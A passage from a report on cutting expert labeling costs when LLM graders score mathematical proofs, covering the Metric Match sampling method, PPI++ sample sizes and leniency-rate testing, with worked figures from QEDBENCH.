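2. A program calculates the average agreement between the judge and the other models over the whole collection.
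3. It draws 20 random samples of the size that the experts can afford to label.
4. It picks the sample in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole collection.
5. Experts label that sample.

Across 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 labels each, this selection method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen this way were as useful as 50 chosen at random. At the *QEDBENCH* pace, grading 25 fewer proofs would save about 18 hours.

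The advantage is much less reliable in any single study. *Metric Match* had the smaller average error in 84% of comparisons, but on a single draw it beat random selection only 54% of the time. The benefit also shrank as the number of labels grew. With 50 labels, it beat random selection in less than half of the single draws for two of the four measures of agreement.

The tests covered ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts but not mathematics, and the method may work less well for proofs. It assumes that a sample typical of the agreement between models is also typical of their agreement with experts. This assumption fails if all the models miss the same subtle errors.

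*Metric Match* is best suited to a first look at a grader, when a team can collect only 20 or 30 labels. It should not be used to choose the sample for PPI++, whose guarantees depend on random selection.

### A plan for each use

The plans below use GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates from *QEDBENCH*, with its ρ² of 0.32, and 44 minutes per proof. They assume one proof per problem from each model.

In every case, the team can first use published proofs with expert scores to choose the grader and its prompt. There is little point in looking for the best grader, because it takes about 960 independent proofs to distinguish two graders that differ in accuracy by 2 percentage points and disagree on 10% of proofs.

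To estimate one model's pass rate to within 5 points, when the true rate is near 67.7%, a team using only expert scores would need 3.84 × 0.219 / 0.05², or about 336 of them. If the grader scores 2,000 proofs and the team uses PPI++, Kim's formula gives about 242 expert scores, on proofs drawn at random. This saves about 69 of the 246 hours of expert time. If the team has only 300 proofs, experts may as well read nearly all of them.

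Suppose one model proves 70% of the problems, another proves 60%, and exactly one of them succeeds on 30% of the problems. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, so experts would need to score both models' proofs of about 228 problems, or 456 proofs. The grader reduces this number less than it does when evaluating a single model. Comparing the models on the same problems removes much of the variation in the experts' scores but leaves the grader's random errors, so ρ² for the differences is only about 0.24. If the grader scored both models' proofs of 1,000 problems, experts would still need to score both proofs for about 183 of them.

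Fiedler notes that labeling each model's proofs separately doubles the number of expert scores a comparison needs, but the size of the gap between the models affects that number even more. Detecting a 30-point lead takes only about 30 problems, or 60 proofs, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 problems per model anyway.

A team that plans to trust single grades has to test the grader's error rates themselves. If the team wants 95% confidence that the leniency rate, the share of flawed proofs the grader passes, is below 5%, it needs 59 flawed proofs, provided the grader fails all of them. A grader with a 5% leniency rate would do that only about 4.9% of the time. If the grader passes one flawed proof, the number needed rises to 93, and if it passes three, to 153. At a pass rate of 67.7%, experts would have to score about 183 proofs to find 59 flawed ones. For a solver that is right 90% of the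 time, they would have to score about 590, which would take more than 430 hours.

| Use | Target | Scores from experts alone | Scores with a grader | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's pass rate | ±5 points | 336 | 242 | 246 → 177 |
| Ranking two models | 80% chance of detecting a 10-point lead | 456 | 366 | 334 → 268 |
| Single grades | Leniency rate below 5% | Not applicable | At least 183 | At least 134 |

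A team validating single grades should have experts reread every proof that was scored as flawed but that the grader passed, because the original expert score may be wrong. The team should also score the proofs in small batches. A grader that passes 38% of flawed proofs has less than a 1% chance of rejecting ten in a row, so scoring about 31 proofs, or 23 hours of work, will almost always be enough to rule it out.
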